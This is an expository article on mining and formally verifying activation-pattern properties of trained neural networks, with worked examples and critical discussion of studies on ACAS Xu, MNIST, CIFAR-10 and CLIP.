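# Mining and Extracting Provable Properties from Trained Neural Networks

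## What it means to prove a property nobody wrote down

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers use it on hardware, security protocols and distributed software, and since the late 2010s researchers have adapted it to neural networks, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) recount in *When to Trust AI*. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including those nobody has tested, but it requires a precise statement of what the system should do.

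Most neural networks have no written statement of the property to be proved. A network that reads handwritten digits learns from labelled images, and nobody can write a condition on the 784 pixel values that defines a 7. People train networks for tasks they cannot program by hand, and Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the whole task.

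The usual workaround is to use labelled data in place of a specification. For an image x with a known label, the network must give the same label to every image that differs from x by at most some small ε in each pixel. This property, local robustness, is easy to state and useful, but it covers only images close to ones that someone has already labelled. Geng and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where they measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel. The network classifies one training image of a 1 as an 8 after an alteration of distance 0.2, so no verifier can prove the network robust within that radius of the training image. That training image is the closest one to a certain test image of a 1, but the distance between them is much greater than 0.2. Proving robustness around every training image would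 still leave the test image uncovered.

Other researchers start from the trained network instead. They propose statements about what the network does, then try to prove each one for every input in some region. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this approach, and its small worked example is a good place to learn the vocabulary.

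### A network small enough to follow by hand

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant, and outputs the larger of the result and zero, written ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The last layer gives one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction. The example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and constants of zero throughout:

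```
a  = ReLU(x1 − x2)           b  = ReLU(x1 + x2)
c  = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b)       d  = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
y1 = c − d                   y2 = −c + d
```

At the input (1, −1) the first layer gives a = 2 and b = 0. The second layer gives c = ReLU(1) = 1 and d = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is (1, −1) and the network predicts class 1.

| Input (x1, x2) | a, b | c, d | Output (y1, y2) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
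| (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | (1, −1) | class 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0 | (0.3, −0.3) | class 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1, 7 | 0, 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | class 2 |

A neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off, for all of them or a chosen few. The pattern "a on, b off" holds exactly when x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which is a wedge opening downwards from the origin. Inside the wedge, b and d are zero and c equals 0.5(x1 − x2), so the network is linear there, with y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2) and y2 = −y1.

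The same thing happens in larger networks. When a pattern fixes the on/off status of a neuron and of every neuron that feeds into it, each neuron in the pattern outputs either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs, and its status adds one linear inequality. Gopinath and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the set of inputs matching such a pattern is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear programming can search such sets quickly. A pattern that fixes only neurons in a later layer generally picks out a union of many convex pieces.

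### From a claim to a query

A property consists of a precondition, which restricts the input or the neurons inside the network, and a postcondition, which restricts the output. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. To check it, a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

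Suppose someone looks at the first three rows of the table and proposes the rule "if a is on, the network predicts class 1". The query is to find numbers x1 and x2 with x1 − x2 > 0 and y1 ≤ y2. The input (4, 3) satisfies both conditions, so the rule is false, even though it agreed with all three samples. Strengthening the precondition to "a on, b off" changes the query to x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and y1 ≤ y2. Inside the wedge where the first two conditions hold, y1 − y2 equals x1 − x2, which is positive, so y1 ≤ y2 is impossible. No counterexample exists, which proves the stronger rule.

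Larger networks need more elaborate methods, because every ReLU that could be either on or off within the region splits the problem in two. Many verifiers avoid most of the splitting by computing rough bounds. For example, we can ask again whether the network always predicts class 1, this time on the box where x1 runs from 2 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts a between 1.5 and 4 and b between 2 and 4.5. The lowest value this allows for 0.5a − 0.2b is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, so c might be zero, the two scores might tie, and the check is inconclusive. But that lowest value can't occur, because a = 1.5 requires x1 = 2 and b = 4.5 requires x1 = 4. If we split the box at x1 = 3 and compute the bounds again, the lower bound on c rises to 0.05 in the left half and 0.35 in the right. Since d stays at zero in both halves, this proves the property. Computing bounds, splitting where they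 are too loose, and computing them again is called branch and bound.

The bounds here are an over-approximation because they put y1 between 0 and 1.6, while its true range is 0.25 to 1.2. If the larger set contains no violation, neither does the true one. For preconditions, the safe choice is an under-approximation. The box with x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from −3 to −2 is one, since it lies inside the wedge, and the proof for the wedge therefore covers it. The half-plane x2 < 0 is not safe, because it contains the wedge but also the point (−2, −1), where both scores are zero and class 1 does not win.

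A verifier can therefore end in three ways:

- **Proved:** no input in the region breaks the postcondition.
- **Counterexample:** the verifier returns a specific input that does, and anyone can run the network on it to check.
- **Timeout or unknown:** the verifier stopped without an answer, and the property may be true or false.

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete one also settles every query given enough time, which it may not have in practice.

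A property reported as proved may also not hold for the network as it runs. Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can give different results for a case very close to the boundary. Verifiers also have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that in the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, even the winning tool incurred one penalty for a wrong answer, and the fourth-placed tool incurred 94. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

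### Why it is hard, and how far the tools reach

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that answered every query quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a quick general method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "p or not q or r". A ReLU network can encode any such list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The sample clause fails only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, and the neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. Each clause gets a neuron of this kind, and the output y1 is 1 minus their sum, so y1 reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A second output, y2, rules out fractional inputs. It sums ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables, and this quantity is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. An input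 with all values between 0 and 1 that gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

The competition includes a benchmark built on this principle, with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and four tools solved all 100 instances, which have up to 100 variables each.

The wider results show no simple limit on network size. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 queries about the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16. That network was already among the benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,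 Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Vision transformers use more complicated arithmetic than plain ReLU layers, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 queries on two of them with at most 76,000 parameters. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound answers, because its designers had filtered out most of the queries with counterexamples. In a separate run on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

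The size of the region matters as well as the size of the network. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel vary. A mined property often covers a far larger part of the input space, so VGG-16's 138 million parameters are a poor guide to how large a network can practically be mined.

### ACAS Xu

Many experiments on mined properties use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing, and the agency has explored an implementation that uses 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other values, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks applies. Every network has six hidden layers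 of 50 ReLU neurons and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, rather than the highest as is usual.

ACAS Xu is popular partly because it avoids the missing-specification problem. Its inputs are few and have physical meaning, so experts could write requirements by hand, such as advising "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is distant and certain headings and speeds hold. The standard set has ten such properties, four that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. These queries also help measure progress in verification. Gopinath and colleagues found that Reluplex, an early verifier, failed to settle one requirement within 12 hours. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. Researchers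 who mine a property from ACAS Xu can also show it to people who know what the aircraft ought to do, which is possible with few other test networks.

### True, broad and wanted

Specification mining is older than its use on neural networks. Tools such as Daikon monitor a conventional program as it runs and report relations among its variables that appear to always hold. Gopinath and colleagues place their work in this tradition and compare an activation pattern to a path through a program's branches. They note that the earlier tools handled small programs full of loops and pointers, while networks are simple in structure but very large. Researchers also tried to extract readable rules from trained networks in the 1990s.

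We can ask three separate questions about any statement mined from a program or a network: whether it is true of the system, how many inputs it covers, and whether anyone wants the behaviour it describes. A verifier checks only whether the statement is true.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which the property applies, and it depends on how one counts them. In the square where x1 and x2 run from −1 to 1, the wedge "a on, b off" takes up a quarter of the area but contains two of the four inputs in the table. The gap between the two measures can be far larger in high dimensions, because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Gopinath and colleagues call coverage "support" and define it as the total probability of the inputs that follow the pattern, which they estimate from a dataset when they have no explicit distribution. They warn that a pattern fixing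 every neuron may hold for a single input and a few near neighbours, which can make a true property almost useless.

The proof does not show whether the behaviour is desirable. Proving that a system meets an ordinary specification is evidence that the system is right, because the specification comes from someone's intentions. A mined property comes from the system's own behaviour, which may be wrong. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network misclassified as a 2, extracted the activation pattern it produced, and computed a box of surrounding images that the network misclassifies in the same way. They offer the box as a debugging aid that gives developers more mistakes to study and use for retraining. The property "every image in this box gets the label 2" has the same form as any other mined property, and only a person who looks at the images can tell that it describes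 a fault.

The dataset's labels are not always a reliable check either. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that follows the pattern they had verified for the digit 1, and they present it as a sign that the data can be imperfect.

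## Mining rules from the neurons that fire

The rule "a on, b off implies class 1" holds in the small network above, but someone has to find such a rule before a verifier can check it. Each neuron in a pattern can be on, off or unconstrained, so even a network with 300 hidden neurons has 3^300 possible patterns, too many to try. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) avoid that search with two algorithms that start from patterns the network produces on real inputs. The first takes the pattern of a single input and loosens it, using a verifier to check every step. The second collects patterns from thousands of inputs, uses a decision tree to find what inputs of one class have in common, and calls the verifier only at the end. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates the decision-tree version.

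### Convex regions and unions of them

An input property has a precondition that describes a region of the input space. A layer property has a precondition that constrains neurons in one hidden layer and includes no conditions on earlier layers.

To build input properties, Gopinath and colleagues use closed patterns, which fix a neuron as on or off only if they also fix every neuron that feeds into it. The inputs that match a closed pattern always form a convex set, and the proof works through the network one layer at a time. A neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(W·x + b) by definition, where x is the input and W and b are constants. Suppose that, for inputs matching the pattern, every neuron feeding into a later neuron also has this form. Those marked as off contribute zero, and those marked as on contribute W·x + b, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. A weighted sum of weighted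 sums is another weighted sum, so the later neuron also computes ReLU(W·x + b), with its own W and b. Marking it as on adds the condition W·x + b > 0, and marking it as off adds W·x + b ≤ 0. Each condition restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap of any number of such half-spaces is convex.

In the running example, suppose a and b are both on. Then a = x1 − x2 and b = x1 + x2, so c = ReLU(0.3x1 − 0.7x2). Adding "c on" to the pattern adds one inequality, 0.3x1 > 0.7x2.

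The argument fails if the pattern does not fix a and b. Neuron c is off at (−2, −2) and (4, 2) but on at their midpoint, (1, 0), so the inputs that match "c off" do not form a convex set.

They do form a union of convex sets, and we can list the pieces by adding each on/off combination of a and b to the pattern. Take the layer pattern "c on, d off", which implies class 1 because y1 then equals c and y2 equals −c. The piece with a on and b off is the wedge from before. The piece with a and b both on also requires 0.3x1 > 0.7x2. The other two combinations are empty, since c cannot be on when a is off. The pieces cover three-sevenths of the square from −1 to 1, while the wedge alone covers a quarter. They include the point (1, 0), which the wedge misses, and they contain every input that the network assigns to class 1.

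The number of pieces can double with every neuron in the earlier layers. In an ACAS Xu network, 200 neurons come before layer 5, so a layer-5 pattern could split into as many as 2^200 convex pieces, although many of them will be empty. Layer properties therefore tend to cover more inputs and are harder to picture. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern too close to the output may cover everything the network assigns to a class, in which case it adds little to the prediction itself.

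### Relaxing the pattern of one input

The first algorithm produces input properties. It needs one input for which the desired postcondition holds, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and record the status of every hidden neuron.
2. Ask the verifier whether this full pattern implies the postcondition. If it does not, add the postcondition itself as a constraint and stop. On a full pattern the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so for a simple postcondition such as "class 1 wins" the result is still a convex region.
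3. Otherwise, drop all the constraints on the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue backwards, one layer at a time, until dropping a layer breaks the proof.
4. Restore that layer, then try dropping its neurons one by one. Leave a neuron out whenever the proof still goes through without it.

The input (1, −1) gives the full pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off", and the verifier confirms that this pattern implies class 1. As we have already seen, the implication still holds without the conditions on c and d. Dropping a and b as well leaves no precondition, and (4, 3) is then a counterexample, so the algorithm restores the first layer's conditions. The input (4, 3) is also a counterexample to "a on" alone, and (−2, −1), where the scores tie, is a counterexample to "b off" alone, so the algorithm returns "a on, b off".

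The result is minimal, meaning that removing any further constraint would make the property false. It may not be the broadest property, since a different starting input or order of removal can lead to a different pattern. In exchange, the number of verifier calls grows only with the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. The broadest of the 22 input properties they list, for the digit 6, covered 3,904 images, but half covered 19 or fewer. One property for the digit 9 had to fix all 100 neurons and covered a single image. Layer properties covered more images, and a pattern on six neurons of layer 7 covered 5,333 images of the digit 0.

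### Learning patterns from many inputs

The second algorithm produces layer properties, and it uses data before it calls the verifier. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes/no tests. Here the examples are inputs from a dataset, and each test checks whether a particular neuron in the chosen layer is on.

1. Run the network on every input in the dataset. Record the status of each neuron in the layer, along with the network's prediction.
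2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's prediction from the neuron statuses. Each path from the root to a leaf is a partial activation pattern.
3. Keep only the pure leaves, where every input in the dataset that follows the path has the same prediction.
4. Sort the patterns by support and ask the verifier to prove them.
5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, strengthen the pattern by fixing every other neuron in the layer whose status is the same for all the supporting inputs. If that fails too, fix the whole layer to the statuses produced by one supporting input. If that also fails, discard the pattern.

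Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method with the four inputs from the earlier table plus (0, 1), which the network assigns to class 2. Their tree yields the rule "a on, b off", which two class-1 inputs satisfy. The leaf "a on, b on" is impure because it contains both (1, 0) and (4, 3), so the algorithm discards it.

The same data shows how strengthening works. A tree that split on b first would stop at "b off", since both inputs with b off belong to class 1. The verifier would reject this rule, with (−2, −1) as a possible counterexample. Both supporting inputs also have a on, so the strengthening step would add "a on" to the pattern, and the verifier would then prove the rule.

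This kind of strengthening does not reduce measured support, because it only adds conditions that the supporting data already meets. Copying the whole layer from a single input is much more drastic and can leave a pattern that few other inputs follow.

Mined patterns can be useful without a proof. Gopinath and colleagues used them to speed up a more accurate MNIST network. If an input matches a pattern at an intermediate layer, the system returns the pattern's class and skips the remaining layers. With verified patterns, this could never change a prediction, but they only tested theirs, on 5,000 images, and kept those with at least 98% accuracy. Running time fell by 22%, while accuracy dropped from 99.43% to 99.03%, which is a small loss in absolute terms but means about 70% more errors.

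### The ACAS Xu study

The most detailed experiment used one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 384,221 labelled inputs. Learning the decision trees took about 45 seconds per layer. The best-supported pattern was in layer 5, for the advisory "clear of conflict". 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the dataset, followed it.

That figure is for the pattern the tree produced, which the verifier did not accept. The proof succeeded within 5 minutes, after two rounds of strengthening, and the final pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many inputs follow this stronger pattern. If the supporting inputs share all the added neuron statuses, the support is still 109,417, but if some statuses came from a single input, it could be far lower.

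They also broke the layer pattern into input properties. For 5,532 of the supporting inputs, they recorded the status of every neuron up to layer 5, which gave 3,600 different patterns. They proved all of them, taking about a minute each on average. Each property covers only about 1.5 inputs in the dataset on average, so all 3,600 together still leave most of the layer pattern's support uncovered.

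A list of 250 linear inequalities is hard for an aviation expert to interpret, so the next step was to fit a box inside each region, giving a range for each of the five inputs. Linear programming finds the box that maximises the total width of the five ranges. In one example, the advisory should be "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the angle to the intruder is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, the relative heading is −2.83, the aircraft's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86, and the intruder's speed is 300. In another box, the intruder is at a distance of 499 and the advisory should be a strong left turn.

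Both boxes fix at least one input at a single value, so they have no volume. Of the 20 further boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 are flat in the same way. The data may be part of the reason, since the method never lets a range extend beyond the values found in the supporting inputs. The objective can also produce flat boxes on its own. In the running example, restricted to the square from −1 to 1, the box inside the wedge with the largest total width is essentially the bottom edge of the square, which has a total width of 2 and no area. A box with x1 from −0.5 to 0.5 and x2 from −1 to −0.5 has an area of 0.5 but a total width of only 1.5.

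Domain experts confirmed that the properties they saw were correct and, according to Gopinath and colleagues, new. They confirmed the same of a property found by looking for a minimal set of input values that guarantees a layer-2 pattern. According to this property, when the distance, angle and heading are held at particular values, the speeds of both aircraft do not matter.

The experts' approval is the study's best evidence that experts can learn something useful about a network from mined properties, but it is limited. Gopinath and colleagues do not say how many experts took part, how many properties they saw, or whether they rejected any. Some of the boxes came from patterns with high support that the verifier could not prove within 12 hours. The 20 boxes in the appendix all came from proved patterns, but Gopinath and colleagues do not say whether the two examples above did. If a box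 came from an unproved pattern, the experts' approval shows that the advice is sensible but does not prove that the network always gives it.

### Patterns as a step in a longer proof

Mined patterns can also help prove requirements that people wrote by hand. To prove that every input in a region A leads to an output satisfying B, we can prove that every input in A follows some layer pattern and that the pattern implies B. Each half should be easier to prove than the whole. The first half involves only the layers up to the pattern's layer, and other proofs that conclude B can reuse the proof that the pattern implies B.

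Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu requirements, all of which call for "clear of conflict" when certain distant aircraft approach. Property 1 covers fast aircraft on nearly opposite headings. Property 2 also covers nearly opposite headings, but over a much wider range of distances and speeds. Property 3 covers any angle and heading when the aircraft itself is near top speed and the intruder is very slow.

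| Requirement | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using the layer-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Property 2 | no answer after 12 hours | 1 hour, plus parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Property 3 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, plus parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

The proof of Property 1 worked as planned. The dataset had 195 inputs in the region with the right advisory, and all of them followed the layer-5 pattern. Proving that the strengthened pattern implies "clear of conflict" took 5 minutes, and proving that the whole region follows the strengthened pattern took another 2.

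The other two regions were too varied for this. The pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 dataset inputs in the region for property 2, and 256 of 441 for property 3. Gopinath and colleagues therefore used it to divide the work. For the inputs that followed the pattern, they recorded the status of every neuron up to layer 5 and checked the requirement separately on each of the resulting convex pieces. They then fitted boxes inside these pieces, split the rest of the region around the boxes, and checked the remaining parts in parallel.

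The two harder proofs therefore established the requirement directly on each piece, without using the layer pattern as a true intermediate step. Their times are also harder to compare than those for property 1, because the direct runs were single queries while the split versions ran many jobs at once, and the paper gives neither the number of jobs nor the total computing time.

Verifiers have since improved enough that none of this is necessary on ACAS Xu. As Kaulen and colleagues recall, the standard queries originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the best current tools settle all of them within the competition's time limit. Property 2 appears to match the sixth of the ten standard requirements, which MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses as a tutorial exercise. Splitting a proof at a hidden layer may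 still help with networks too large for today's verifiers. The 2025 *Prophecy* paper lists it among the tool's applications but gives no new timings.

### What Prophecy proves

The current tool, Prophecy, can mine both on/off patterns and rules with numerical thresholds, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02". Users choose a postcondition, and Prophecy learns the decision tree, tests the rules on separate data and passes selected ones to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2026) demonstrated the tool at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April.

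When a user asks for a proof, Prophecy picks the rule with the highest support for the chosen label, then sends the verifier a query narrower than the rule. It takes all the training inputs that satisfy the rule, finds the smallest and largest value of each input feature and of each neuron in the layer, and restricts the query to those ranges. The neuron ranges stay within the rule's conditions because all of these inputs satisfy the rule. The proof does not cover an unusual image that satisfies the rule but falls outside these ranges.

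Prophecy then uses the verifier to check, separately for each rival label, whether that label's score can exceed the predicted label's score. If the verifier rules out every rival, the property holds throughout the restricted region. If it finds a counterexample or times out, Prophecy tries again with the remaining labels.

The second attempt fixes every neuron in the layer to the exact value that one supporting input produces. In a feed-forward network, the values at one layer determine everything after it, so every input that meets this condition must have the same output as the supporting input. The third attempt also fixes the input, so it proves only what the network outputs for that one input, which running the network would also show. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this last attempt always succeeds, which guarantees that the algorithm stops.

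The 2019 procedure discarded a pattern when strengthening failed, whereas the published version of the new algorithm keeps shrinking the claim until it is trivially true and then returns "true". Users need to know which attempt proved a rule, because only a proof from the first attempt covers a region of inputs that behave in different ways.

Two examples from a small MNIST network show how much the difficulty of proving a rule depends on the layer it refers to. The first is a rule for the digit 5 that covers 4,332 training images, about 81% of those the network correctly classifies as 5. Marabou proved it on the first attempt in 15 seconds. The rule refers to the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the class scores. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so if the neurons are the class scores, 5 must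 score higher than eight of the other digits, and it remains only to prove the same for 9, whose limit is 2,664.

A rule for the digit 2 comes from the layer before, which has 32 neurons. It covers 917 training images and gives more information about how the network reaches its decision, but it is much harder to prove. On the first attempt, Marabou ruled out the labels 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. This proves that the network never ranks any digit from 4 to 9 above 2 within the restricted region, though it may still rank 0, 1 or 3 above 2.

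The postcondition can also change between mining and proof. Prophecy mined both of these rules from images that the network classified correctly, but the verifier checks only what the network predicts, since nobody has labelled every possible image in the region. The difference matters for the digit-2 rule, because about 5% of the validation images that matched it were not 2s that the network classified correctly.

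A model that estimates the noise from an aerofoil raises the same problem. Gopinath and colleagues mined rules for inputs where the estimate was within 0.192 of the true value. Because the true value is unknown for most inputs in the region, they used a weaker postcondition, which requires the estimate to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen in the supporting training data. A model could satisfy this weaker postcondition even if its estimates were wrong for every new input.

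### A trial on CLIP

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the mining step on a much larger model, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP matches images with captions, and it can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best. It correctly classified 98% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers looked for rules, based on 263,168 activation values in one of the model's inner layers, that would distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones.

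They split 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones into a training set and a test set. Prophecy extracted the rules in 81 seconds. Nobody tried to prove the rules, so the only evidence for them comes from the test images. The best rule for correct classifications had a precision of 67%, meaning that 67% of the test images that matched it were correctly classified. The best rule for incorrect classifications had a precision of 36%. Both rules had 100% precision on the training images.

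Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these results, but neither rule clearly did better than picking test images at random. The percentages they report imply that the test set contained 100 correct and 49 incorrect classifications, so random picks would have a precision of about 67% for correct classifications and 33% for incorrect ones. The first rule did no better than this. The second matched only 11 images, 4 of which were misclassified, and 11 is too few to rule out luck.

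Separate rules for cars and trucks did not solve the problem. The rule for correctly classified cars was right about 26 of the 44 test images that matched it, or 59%. CLIP had classified 70% of all the cars in the test set correctly, so the rule was less accurate than assuming that every car was classified correctly. With over 263,000 activation values to choose from and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find a few thresholds that separate the training data by chance.

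## Activation patterns shared by a whole class

Each decision-tree rule in the previous section comes from a single layer, and a class may need several of them. In 2022 Geng and colleagues proposed using one neural activation pattern (NAP) per class, drawn from all the hidden layers, as the missing specification. If a verifier accepts the pattern for the digit 1, the network provably labels any image that follows it as 1, however far the image is from the training images.

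### Mining and checking a pattern

The mining procedure runs the network on every training input of one class and computes, for each hidden neuron, the share of those inputs that turn it on. Given a chosen threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if its share is at least δ and off if its share is at most 1 − δ. All other neurons are unconstrained. The procedure uses no inputs from other classes.

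In the table for the small network from earlier, the three class-1 inputs are (1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). All three turn a and c on and leave d off, but only (1, 0) turns b on. With δ = 1 the pattern is "a on, c on, d off". With δ = 0.6 the pattern also includes "b off", because b is off for two of the three inputs. The input (1, 0) then no longer follows the pattern. A lower δ makes the pattern longer and stricter, although Geng and colleagues call it a relaxation.

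They then ask a verifier up to three things about a pattern:

- Region check: does every input that follows the pattern get the right label?
- Ball check: does every input that follows the pattern and lies within distance ε of a chosen image get the right label?
- Overlap check, which they call non-ambiguity: is it impossible for an input to follow the patterns of two different classes?

The verifier has to search for an overlap between two patterns only if they don't directly conflict, meaning that no neuron is on in one and off in the other. For example, the class-2 inputs (4, 3) and (0, 1) share the pattern "b on, c off, d on". The class-1 pattern requires c to be on, so no input can follow both.

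If two patterns for different classes both pass the region check, they can't overlap, since the network gives each input one label. But two patterns that don't overlap can still fail the check, because each can contain misclassified inputs.

### What the verifier proved on MNIST

The main experiment used an MNIST network from the 2021 verification competition with four layers of 256 neurons. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the region check for the digit 1, so every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input space, gets the label 1. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 (84%). Geng and colleagues' abstract gives the figure as 84% of the MNIST data, but it covers only the digit 1, and they report no such proof for the other nine digits.

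It is still a large improvement on balls. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 around the training images contain none of the test images. The digit-1 pattern's region is easier to verify than its size suggests, because the verifier never has to split on a neuron whose status the pattern fixes. According to the paper, the pattern fixes 745 of the network's 1,024 neurons, leaving fewer than 300 undecided.

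The table shows how many test images follow their own digit's pattern. The last column counts the images that follow the pattern of some other digit, added up over all ten patterns.

| δ | Digit 0 (of 980) | Digit 1 (of 1,135) | Digit 8 (of 974) | All digits (of 10,000) | Wrong-digit matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 1,124 | 941 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 959 | 696 | 7,815 | 24 |
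| 0.95 | 376 | 456 | 192 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 126 | 44 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1 the patterns cover almost everything, but they are too loose for the proofs to succeed. Marabou found inputs that follow the digit-1 pattern and lie within 0.2 of an image of a 1, but get a different label. The patterns also overlap. For any two of the ten, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both. At δ = 0.99 they proved that no two patterns overlap.

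At that threshold, coverage of the other nine digits ranges from 71% for the digit 8 to 82% for the digit 9, but the ball checks show that the digit-9 figure can't count as verified coverage. Geng and colleagues took seven images from the competition that are known not to be robust at radius 0.05. When they considered only inputs that also follow the δ = 0.99 pattern, all seven passed at 0.05 and six passed at 0.3. Within 0.3 of the remaining image, a 9, Marabou found an input that follows the digit-9 pattern but that the network classifies as a 4. That input is also a counterexample to the region check, so following the digit-9 pattern doesn't guarantee that the network outputs 9, even though the pattern doesn't overlap with the one for 4.

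Two of the six successes are images of 1s, which the region proof already covers. Adding a pattern doesn't make the network more robust. The misclassified images still exist within 0.05 of the originals, but the proof excludes them because they don't follow the pattern.

Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 as following their verified pattern for 1, but in the counts, no test image of another digit follows that pattern at δ = 0.99, the threshold they verified. Eight do at δ = 1, where the pattern has counterexamples. If the 7 is one of those eight, no proof covers it. The paper's appendix shows other images whose labels differ from the network's predictions, and Geng and colleagues think most people would label them as the network does.

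### Why coverage collapses

Geng and colleagues define the patterns they want as those that at least a share δ of the class follows in full. Their mining rule only approximates this, because it tests neurons one at a time. Suppose a pattern fixes 200 neurons, and each matches for 99% of the class, independently of the others. Then only about 13% of the class matches all 200, since 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

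A pattern of 745 neurons can cover 84% of the 1s only because the neurons are far from independent and many match for well over 99% of the class. But lowering δ adds neurons with more exceptions, and the pattern excludes any input that is an exception for even one neuron. If 20 independent neurons each matched 90% of the time, all 20 would match only 12% of the time. At δ = 0.90, the digit-0 pattern covers 111 of 980 test images (11%), although each of its neurons matches for at least 90% of the training images of a 0.

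This makes the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, hard to interpret. Geng and colleagues again started from seven images known not to be robust, this time at radius 0.012 and for a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern exists at δ = 1. At radius 0.12, ten times larger, Marabou verified none of the seven with the δ = 0.99 pattern, two with δ = 0.95 and three with δ = 0.90.

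Each of these checks ruled out only one wrong class, the next in the list of labels, whereas the MNIST checks considered all nine. The paper doesn't report how many CIFAR-10 images follow the patterns. On MNIST, the patterns covered 8% of the test set at the same threshold of 0.90. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger ball has 10^3072 times the volume of the smaller one, but the proof applies only to the part of the larger ball that follows the pattern, and they didn't measure the size of that part.

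### Dropping the neurons a proof doesn't need

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* takes the opposite approach to the coverage problem. It starts with a class pattern that the verifier accepts and removes neurons as long as the proof still holds. Removing a neuron can only enlarge the region that the pattern covers. The resulting pattern is minimal in the same sense as those that Gopinath and colleagues obtained from single inputs.

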